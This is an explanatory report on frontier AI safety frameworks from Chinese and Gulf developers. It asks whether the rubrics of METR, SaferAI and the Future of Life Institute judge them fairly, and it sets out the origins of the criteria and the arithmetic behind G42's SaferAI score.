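# Do Western-derived rubrics fairly assess Chinese and Gulf frontier AI safety frameworks?

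## What is being rated, and which Chinese and Gulf developers have a safety framework?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and a model that its developer can no longer control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework, and so does G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

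Outside organisations compare and score these frameworks and the companies behind them. Their rubrics (the criteria, scale and weights) grew largely out of American company policies and Western risk management, but assessors now also apply them to developers in China and the Gulf. G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta in one rating, while Chinese companies with strong models got Ds and Fs in another. A low grade alone doesn't show whether a company does little safety work, does the work without publishing it, or does it in a form the rubric doesn't cover.

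Four organisations do most of the assessing. METR, an American research non-profit, lists the published frameworks and compares their contents but does not grade them. SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, scored the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, reports on AI safety work in China and assesses Chinese developers.

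A framework's core is a conditional promise. Judging by the passages in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), G42's promise is roughly that if a model could enable someone with only introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, G42 must apply substantially stronger safeguards. The level of model ability that triggers this requirement is the capability threshold.

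That sentence can't work on its own. The developer needs tests that bring out everything a model can do, or it won't notice when a model reaches the threshold. It needs to protect the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, from theft, and to stop users from misusing the model once it is on sale. It also needs to decide in advance when it would stop and who would check that it did. METR sorts all this into nine elements and records which of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 contain each one. Six contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

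That check shows only whether a developer has a framework, not how good it is. G42's framework covers two kinds of threat, biological and cyber, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). The category is also loose. Three of the twelve documents, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, count as frameworks even though, by METR's reading, they set no capability thresholds.

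### The Seoul Commitments

Much of the case for holding Chinese and Gulf developers to this standard rests on a promise some of them made. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists one Chinese company, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI), and two from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops openly available language models.

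The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. They commit each company to assess risks before deploying a model and, where appropriate, during training. The company must also set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, give examples, and state what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. At the extreme, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk below the threshold. The last few paragraphs cover internal accountability and transparency to outsiders.

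The Seoul Commitments give home governments a role that matters for companies in China and the Gulf. Companies are to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share it with trusted actors. A company could therefore honour a fair part of the commitments by talking privately to Beijing or Abu Dhabi, and foreign assessors would not see it. That exception is hard to apply to the framework itself, though, because it concerns how much a company reveals about carrying out its commitments, and the signatories promised to publish the framework.

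The other detail is that the commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it doesn't need a framework yet, though METR has drafted a sample framework for such "pre-frontier" developers. This argument would be harder for Z.ai to make than for most signatories. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release in June 2026. Z.ai also promised to publish by a fixed date, and the promise did not depend on how its models ranked by then.

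Only one Chinese company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached others beforehand, and does not take their absence as proof that they weren't interested. The UK government's list of signatories, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained further names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted a significant increase in Chinese companies, including MiniMax. 01.AI also signed, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three.

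METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. G42 was the only one of the five Chinese and Emirati signatories to have done so, compared with eleven of the other fifteen. The four exceptions among those fifteen were Mistral, Inflection AI, IBM and Samsung, though IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR does not count. Mistral is French and works under the EU's AI rules, so missing the deadline is not unique to Chinese developers. The gap between one in five and eleven in fifteen is still wide, but one more framework from Z.ai or MiniMax would double the smaller figure.

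### The China AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese firms, including most of the large developers, endorsed a separate set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight of them: DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. The pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

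The firms agreed to set up clear processes for identifying and mitigating risk throughout development. Concordia AI lists six main undertakings:

- put resources into dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- strengthen data security
- secure the software and hardware that AI runs on
- increase transparency and make outside oversight possible
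- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and for AI in robots and other physical machines

Much of the Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul Commitments. Singer finds some of the wording identical and thinks the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The Chinese pledge is more demanding in places, with fuller requirements on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects.

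The Chinese pledge omits the red lines on which a frontier safety framework depends. The Seoul Commitments are built around such lines and what a company does on reaching one, but a firm could keep all six of the Chinese pledge's undertakings without ever stating which abilities would make it hold a model back. Concordia AI's summary of the pledge also doesn't include any duty to publish a framework. Singer suggests that red lines were left out because they could have looked too restrictive when the government, still worried about the economic effects of a crackdown on technology companies, wanted to signal that it was embracing AI. That's plausible, but it is Singer's inference and not something the drafters have stated.

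The pledge has no binding enforcement, but CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluation. Outside assessors can see this information only if CAICT or the company publishes it. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also used the request to encourage signatories to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is evidence against the claim that the framework is a Western form with no place in China, since a think tank under a Chinese ministry was pointing Chinese companies to the two best-known American examples within months of the Seoul summit.

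### The inventory

The table shows the status of each of the main Chinese and Gulf developers and the date of the evidence. "Seoul" and "China" refer to the two pledges.

| Developer | Country | Pledges signed | Own framework published? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Seoul | Yes | METR, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Seoul | No | METR, December 2025 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Neither | None listed | METR, December 2025 |
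| Z.ai | China | Seoul, China | No | Future of Life Institute, 3 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | China | No | Future of Life Institute, 3 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | China | No | Future of Life Institute, 3 June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | Seoul, China | No | METR, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | Seoul, China | No | METR, December 2025 |
| Moonshot | China | Not Seoul; China unconfirmed | None listed | METR, December 2025 |
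| Tencent | China | Not Seoul; China unconfirmed | None listed | METR, December 2025 |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence company by company, and Z.ai filled in its survey, so it is unlikely that a Z.ai framework went unnoticed. For Humain, Moonshot and Tencent, the only evidence is their absence from METR's inventory. METR names the signatories that have failed to publish but has no such list for companies that never signed, so "none listed" is a weaker finding than "no". The older entries could also be out of date.

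No new framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax was publicly known by late October 2026. However, some of these companies have announced increasingly specific safety measures.

In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the open release of the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that it says rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. A Concordia AI researcher, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), said it was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese lab publicly gave safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai also described layers of protection that screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai has no safety framework, but it did one of the main things frameworks are for by holding a model back. Outsiders have no advance statement of when it would do so again.

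Moonshot went a step further on 24 October 2026, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related data from training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, but it still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Moonshot also said it aims to keep back any open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is nearer to a capability threshold than anything among the six Chinese undertakings, but it covers only one kind of risk, and it allows Moonshot to release open weights with greater hacking ability as rival models improve.

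Whether Tencent has a safety framework depends on what counts as one. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* credits the company with an AI-safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, and Alibaba with governance principles such as reliability, privacy protection and human oversight. Neither description mentions severe risks or thresholds. METR left IBM off its list of published frameworks because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and judging by Mint's description, it would probably exclude Tencent's document for the same reason. METR's distinction isn't clear-cut, though, since its list includes Cohere, whose framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

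Published test results could in principle make up for a missing framework, but Chinese developers have published few. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, went through 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. The 3.6% figure is a little unfair because the count begins two years before any company anywhere had a frontier safety framework, there is no comparable figure for American developers, and the companies may have tested in private. These objections weigh less against the narrower finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities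 across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

The fairness question therefore differs between the Gulf and China. In the Gulf, G42 has a published framework, so anyone can compare it with SaferAI's rubric and dispute its marks. Most of the Chinese companies that assessors grade have no such document, although they are subject to state rules on AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has published a framework of its own. When a panel grades DeepSeek or Alibaba on "safety frameworks", it is judging the lack of one, plus whatever else it decides to take into account.

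The two cases are also not rated on the same scale. SaferAI scores only published frameworks, which excludes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, while the Future of Life Institute grades those three but no Gulf company. Comparing G42's SaferAI score with Z.ai's Future of Life Institute grade therefore doesn't show which company is safer. G42 is the only Gulf company rated because, as far as the record shows, the Technology Innovation Institute and Humain have not published a framework either.

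## Where do the criteria come from, and how Western are they?

The criteria come from two main sources. One is a handful of policies that leading American AI companies wrote about their own models, which METR then compared. The other is risk management from industries like nuclear power, aviation and finance, which SaferAI turned into a rubric partly because its staff thought the companies' policies were weak. Neither source began in China or the Gulf. Whether these origins make the criteria unfair to Chinese and Gulf frameworks varies a lot from one criterion to the next.

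### How three company policies became a checklist

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic loosely modelled the policy's safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

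A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published its own view of what such a policy needs. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components:

- limits: which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to keep scaling up
- protections: what it would take to contain the risk
- evaluation: how the developer would catch early warning signs
- response: whether it would pause if capabilities outran protections
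- accountability: how outsiders could check that the developer keeps its word and doesn't rush through changes to the policy

METR had already been consulting with several parties on the idea, so it helped shape the kind of document that it later described.

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That August, METR compared the three frameworks and found eight shared components. By March 2025, nine more developers had published frameworks, including G42 and Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR split the component on halting development and deployment into two, then checked the new frameworks for the resulting nine elements. The table shows each element, the closest of METR's 2023 components, and how many of the twelve frameworks contained the element at two dates.

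| Element | Nearest 2023 component | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Limits | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protections | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Protections | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Response | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Response | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | Evaluation | 7 | 7 |
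| Timing and frequency of tests | Evaluation | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy over time | Accountability | 12 | 12 |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI assessment, names two other organisations that, like METR, describe frameworks without scoring them: the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

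A description like this can still turn into a standard without anyone deciding that it should. METR drew its list from what three early adopters had in common. A later framework can lack one of those elements, but it can't easily add a new one to the list. None of the nine newcomers has done so, and apart from the split, the headings cover the same ground as in 2024. Naver has five of the nine elements. Cohere, a Canadian company whose framework concentrates on risks to its business customers, has four. Some of the missing elements are probably real gaps, but if METR had started with Cohere and Naver, its headings would have been different, and Anthropic's framework might have seemed incomplete instead.

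The gaps don't follow a regional pattern, though. G42 has all nine elements, while Nvidia and Naver each have five. Two non-Western companies are too few to prove much, but an Emirati developer can evidently match the full list.

The frameworks also show signs of convergence. Between March and December 2025, the total number of elements present across the twelve frameworks rose from 84 to 89, out of a possible 108. Cohere, Meta, Nvidia and xAI account for all the gains. Some of the change may come from METR reading unchanged text differently, but xAI did replace its draft with a final version, which gained two elements and lost one. Stelling and colleagues report that the final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, yet METR still counts xAI as having thresholds. A company can therefore match more of METR's list while its commitments become less specific.

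The Seoul Commitments already covered much of the list when METR made its first comparison, and governments have since given parts of it more force. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. METR's December 2025 edition quotes both alongside the company excerpts.

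So one company's voluntary policy became a legal duty in its home state in roughly two years. METR had hoped for something like this. In 2023 it expected outsiders to compare and criticise the policies, and thought tested company practice would help regulators write better rules. It added that rules shouldn't simply copy the companies, since outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers set for themselves. That caveat covers standards that are too low, but not standards that fit one country's companies better than another's.

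### Risk management from other industries

The second tradition behind the criteria starts with criticism of the same American companies. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that company policies generally ignored the risk management literature. They said the policies lacked a well-defined level of acceptable risk and a systematic way to identify risks.

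Campos and colleagues, nearly all of them at SaferAI, looked at the risk management steps that most industries share and organized their own scheme into four parts. Risk identification means listing the known risks, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and translating that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring of whether they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges and audits them, and what outsiders are told.

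The analysis part depends on three terms. A risk tolerance is a level of risk the developer commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them.

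Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. A developer sets its risk tolerance at less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. It works through how criminals might use or steal the model and concludes that, without better security, the danger becomes too great once the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. That score is the threshold for the key risk indicator. Once the model reaches it, the developer's security must be at level 3 on a scale of protection against model theft, which is the threshold for the key control indicator. If the developer can't reach that level, it must pause development.

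Any two of these quantities determine the third. Let R(k, c) be the yearly chance of the damage, given a capability score k and a level of control c. The developer needs R(k, c) to stay below 1%. R rises with k and falls with c, so a model that scores 60% needs some minimum level of control. If the tolerance were 0.5%, the same model would need stronger security than level 3, which would be enough only for a weaker model.

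The hard part is estimating R. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds. The experts could be asked, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised the probability of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capabilities and risks are still difficult to establish. Risk estimation is much more advanced in aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

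A Chinese developer could do the same calculation with yuan and a Chinese company. It's less clear who should set the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it "through democratically legitimate processes", and they ask developers to set their own only because frontier AI lacks regulatory oversight.

Campos and colleagues give a similar reason for making governance a separate part. An earlier review of risk management practice, by Raz and Hillson (2005), put it under planning. Campos and colleagues followed the US standards agency NIST in separating it, because AI had little regulation and its risk management was young. SaferAI weights the four parts equally, so governance makes up a quarter of each company's score. The lack of regulation is a weaker reason for separating governance in a country where officials already check models, but only for the risks they check.

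SaferAI broke the four parts into 65 weighted criteria. One criterion is whether a framework sets out a risk tolerance, at least in qualitative terms, for every risk it covers. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, and no company comes close to meeting it. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%. SaferAI built the rubric to show how far American companies fall short of other industries, so it's misleading to describe it as a summary of American company policy.

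The Future of Life Institute seems to have adopted the four-part scheme for the Safety Frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index. That domain has four indicators, which is consistent with this, but a matching number is weak evidence on its own. The domain is also a small part of the index. According to the institute's two-page summary, the Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators across six domains, and most of them concern matters outside the framework document.

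### A rubric that prescribes less

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, took a different approach. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria under three questions, which roughly follow the three outcomes in the Seoul Commitments:

- Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? (credibility and robustness)
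- Will the company follow it? (feasibility, compliance and empowerment of the staff responsible)
- Can outsiders be confident of both? (transparency and external scrutiny)

Twenty-one indicators define the criteria. Graders give a framework a letter grade on each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The paper includes a table of sample grades for hypothetical frameworks. It also describes three ways to use the rubric: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study in which experts discuss their grades and can revise them, and an audit in which graders see confidential material and meet key staff.

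Most of these criteria concern whether something works and don't prescribe its form. A grader checking whether anyone monitors compliance could accept a board committee, a ministry or an arrangement the rubric's designers had never seen. The audit option would also help developers that do safety work without publishing it, as some Chinese companies may.

Neutral criteria make the scores depend much more on the graders. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that this could limit how many people can grade credibly, and that the six tiers might be hard to tell apart. They also weight every criterion equally, though they doubt that all are equally important. A panel that knows American companies well but Chinese ones poorly could give biased answers even to very neutral questions.

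Stelling and colleagues prefer specific criteria because a company can't tell from a word like "robustness" what it should do. They expect that a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria would also score well on broader rubrics like this one. That's plausible, but a high score on a broad rubric doesn't imply a high score on theirs. A developer might keep risks acceptable in a way that none of the 65 criteria mentions, and it would then earn credit under the broad rubric but not under the detailed one. The fairness complaint is strongest where a Chinese or Gulf developer can show it has done this.

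### What the companies added to international standards

Comparing American companies' frameworks with rules that other industries and countries use can show which criteria are peculiar to those companies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It mainly uses ISO 31000, the general guideline on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that guideline to AI.

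There is plenty of overlap. Both kinds of document assign responsibilities, set some standard for judging risks, prescribe responses and call for updates. The differences are more useful here. Company frameworks name particular catastrophic risks in advance, use early tests to decide when deeper ones are necessary, and often provide for outside experts to test the model. They also list safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release. The standards contain little of this. They tend instead to ask for things that the companies leave vague or omit:

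- what the organisation means by risk
- why it put its thresholds where it did
- how a test result translates into likelihood and severity
- how it will find risks that aren't on the original list
- whether the people responsible have enough resources

Capability thresholds, for example, come first on METR's list, and many people in AI safety see a framework without them as unserious. The ISO standards instead use "risk criteria", the terms on which an organisation judges whether a risk matters. A threshold on what a model can do is one such criterion, though under the standards it would preferably be tied to likelihood and consequences. A developer that limited the estimated probability of mass casualties but listed no forbidden capabilities would satisfy the general standard and might still miss METR's first element. That probability is also harder to measure than capabilities, which is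 a fair reason for the companies to have settled on capabilities.

This comparison has its own slant. Three of its 23 authors work at SaferAI, none lists a Chinese or Gulf affiliation, and G42's framework is not among the five. China's standards body belongs to ISO, so the international standards are more plausibly shared than a policy written in San Francisco. But membership doesn't show that Chinese AI standards follow ISO 31000 in practice.

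General risk management standards also vary. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could follow it closely with mostly commercial objectives. The ISO standard for medical devices instead combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its vocabulary from ISO, but two ISO documents differ on what counts as a response to risk. The paper uses "risk mitigation", which covers only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, because ISO 31000's broader "risk treatment" also covers passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Insurance, for example, might protect a developer's finances, but it wouldn't make a pandemic less likely. Rubrics for severe AI risks need the narrower meaning, and that choice doesn't seem especially Western.

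### Sorting the criteria by origin

The table sorts the main criteria by their closest origin. Several could go in more than one group.

| Criterion | Closest origin | Trace of that origin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds for named risks | US company practice | Shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capability | US company practice | General standards leave the technique open |
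| Conditions for halting development or deployment | US company practice | Present in the first three frameworks |
| A stated risk tolerance | General risk management | Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power |
| A procedure for finding new risks | General risk management | ISO 31000 |
| A check on the risk left after safeguards | General risk management | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
| Top managers who answer for risk, with separate oversight | General risk management | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 |
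| An audit or risk committee of the board | Western law | The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
| Internal auditors who report to that committee | Western law | New York Stock Exchange listing rules |
| External auditors | Western law | US securities regulation |
| Public disclosure of risks and governance | Western law | US annual reports; California's Senate Bill 53 |
| Public consultation on the risk tolerance | Western civic institutions | The appeal to democratic legitimacy in Campos and colleagues |

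The company-practice criteria did originate in the West, but their origin is weak evidence of whether they suit other places. A developer in Hangzhou needs to find out before release whether its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, just as a developer in San Francisco does. CAICT referred Chinese companies to the American examples, so it evidently saw some value in them.

Criteria with roots in American corporate law are easier to object to. Campos and colleagues cite US statutes, listing rules and securities regulations to explain why AI developers need audit committees and external auditors. Those rules exist largely to protect shareholders, so DeepSeek, which has no public shareholders, never had that reason to set up the same committees. But these committees and auditors are an American form of a general risk management principle, that someone without a stake in a launch should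 check the decision.

That form isn't confined to America either. Alibaba listed its shares in New York in 2014, so it is familiar with US disclosure rules. In SaferAI's assessment, G42 ranked second to Anthropic on governance, the dimension with the most criteria of this kind. A rubric that shut out companies from other legal systems shouldn't produce that result, although one Abu Dhabi company's score can't show that the rubric is fair to companies in Beijing.

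The criteria that transfer least well between countries are probably the ones that depend on conditions outside the company. An anonymous reporting channel is more useful where the law protects the people who use it. Public consultation works only if people feel free to object, and outside scrutiny works only if outsiders can publish unwelcome findings. A developer in a country without those conditions could write the right provisions into its framework and score well for safeguards that do very little. Under the same criterion, another developer could get no credit for being subject to strict state inspection.

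There is also a limit to how much these criteria could distort a SaferAI score, because governance makes up a quarter of the total and only some of its criteria come from Western law or civic life. The emphasis on publication matters more. SaferAI scores only what a company has put in its framework, and ten of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators fall under information sharing.

Western rules themselves differ on who should see a framework. California requires the developer to post it on its website, while the EU Code of Practice has the developer supply it to the EU's AI Office. Chinese signatories that report to CAICT are closer to the European arrangement, though only under a voluntary pledge.

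## Why did G42 outscore Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI's rating?

G42 scored higher mostly because it wrote more about governance, which makes up a quarter of SaferAI's rating. G42 promises an oversight committee, yearly outside audits and an anonymous reporting channel, while Google DeepMind refers vaguely to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". G42 scored below both Google DeepMind and Meta on the rest of the rubric, which covers finding, measuring and reducing risks. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which may have raised G42's score.

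### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, giving each of the 780 scores as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't address, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% if only minor gaps remain. SaferAI made the steps smaller at the bottom to separate companies that ignore a criterion from those that barely mention it. For every score, SaferAI published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can check each of G42's scores.

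SaferAI weighted its criteria by how important it thought they were, so some count for much more than others. The criterion on external auditors, for example, makes up half of the audit section, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total. Full marks on it therefore add 2.5 points to a company's overall score (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025). Covering the main known risks is worth up to 5 points, and having a management risk committee about 1.6.

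SaferAI also gives less credit for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will", because it thinks outsiders should be able to tell in advance what a company will do. Companies have some flexibility in how they meet a criterion. For example, a developer without strong tests of its own can still get full marks on some criteria by having outsiders run the tests.

In its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI counted everything a company had published. It now leaves out model cards and research papers, partly because they may describe practices the company has since dropped, and partly because large companies publish much more than small ones. The change probably helps G42, which can match Google DeepMind in one document much more easily than in years of safety research.

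One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did the rest. Two more then checked that all the scores were consistent across companies. All four co-wrote the assessment, and every author was at SaferAI at the time.

### The arithmetic behind third place

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows six of the twelve developers. Its last column is a simple average of the three dimensions other than governance.

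| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 23.3% |
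| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% | 7.3% |

G42 leads Meta by 23 points on governance, which is worth 5.75 points overall. It loses 2.75 of those on the other three dimensions and finishes 3 points ahead. Its governance lead over Google DeepMind is 27 points, or 6.75 overall, and it again loses 2.75 on the other dimensions, so it finishes 4 points ahead. If the rating excluded governance, G42 would drop from third place to fifth.

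G42 would still outscore Google DeepMind and Meta if governance counted for somewhat less than its current quarter of the total. If the other three dimensions split the rest of the weight equally, governance's weight would have to fall to about 14% before Meta caught up with G42, and to about 12% before Google DeepMind did.

G42's lead over Meta comes almost entirely from two promises: to use external auditors and to have a management risk committee. G42 scored 90% on both, while Meta scored 10% for auditors and 25% for the committee. These differences add 2 points and 1 point to G42's overall lead. Google DeepMind scored 10% and 0% on the same criteria, which accounts for 3.4 points of G42's 4-point lead over it.

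Google DeepMind hurt its own rating by rewriting its framework while SaferAI was assessing it. The earlier version named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, but the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still exist, but SaferAI only credits what is in the current document. Naming them again wouldn't have closed the gap, though. Even if it had raised Google DeepMind from 10% to 90% for having an advisory committee and from 10% to 75% for describing its governance publicly, the company's overall score would have risen by less than a point.

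The paper gives two different governance scores for G42. The main results give 38%, which matches the detailed scores, but an appendix table and part of the discussion give 42%. The difference comes from incident response and internal audit, two criteria on which the appendix table has higher scores. For internal audit alone, the paper gives G42 50%, 25% and 10% in different places, a range that changes its total by one point. With a governance score of 42%, G42's total would be 25%, and it would still rank third.

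Other assessors put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, reversing SaferAI's order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since other assessors also count research and model cards. Scope can't fully explain it, because the Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately and gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in July 2026. But SaferAI scores the two companies only one point apart, so SaferAI and the institute disagree only slightly about frameworks. G42's place can't be checked against either of the other assessors, because the institute doesn't grade G42 and Stelling and colleagues report no AI Lab Watch score for it.

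### What G42 promises

G42's biological threshold covers helping novices as well as designing new biological weapons that could do much more damage. Its hacking threshold is the ability to automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

G42's testing starts with checks that need few resources. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model already known to be well below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below that threshold too. Its preliminary tests also use public benchmarks, such as WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. If these tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs deeper tests with techniques such as fine-tuning, so that it doesn't underestimate the model. For biology, the most ambitious option is a trial in which people do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. For hacking,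 G42 tests whether the model can break into secured targets in a safe environment.

A model that reaches either threshold needs safeguards at the second of four levels, for both deployment and security. The deployment safeguards are filtering prompts in real time, reviewing stored conversations for unusual behaviour and releasing the model to trusted users first. For security, G42 restricts access to the weights by role and location, separates the systems that hold them from the rest of its network, and has staff and outsiders look for weaknesses. If G42 can't reach the required deployment level, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't reach the security level, it must stop developing the model's capabilities. It must also then add a higher threshold to the framework, with stronger safeguards.

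SaferAI gave G42 90% for its security targets, the highest mark of the twelve, because each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. The second level, for example, should make theft of the weights highly unlikely even by a state-sponsored group. The measures for reaching these targets got only 50%, because some are vague and G42 has not yet defined the fourth level. G42 got 10% on security and 0% on deployment for evidence that its measures would be enough.

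Another weakness is that G42 names benchmarks but doesn't say what result would be worrying, and SaferAI gave it 10% for measurable thresholds. That low mark is not unusual. SaferAI gave xAI 10% and Magic, an American coding start-up, 25% on the same criterion, although METR singles out both companies for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

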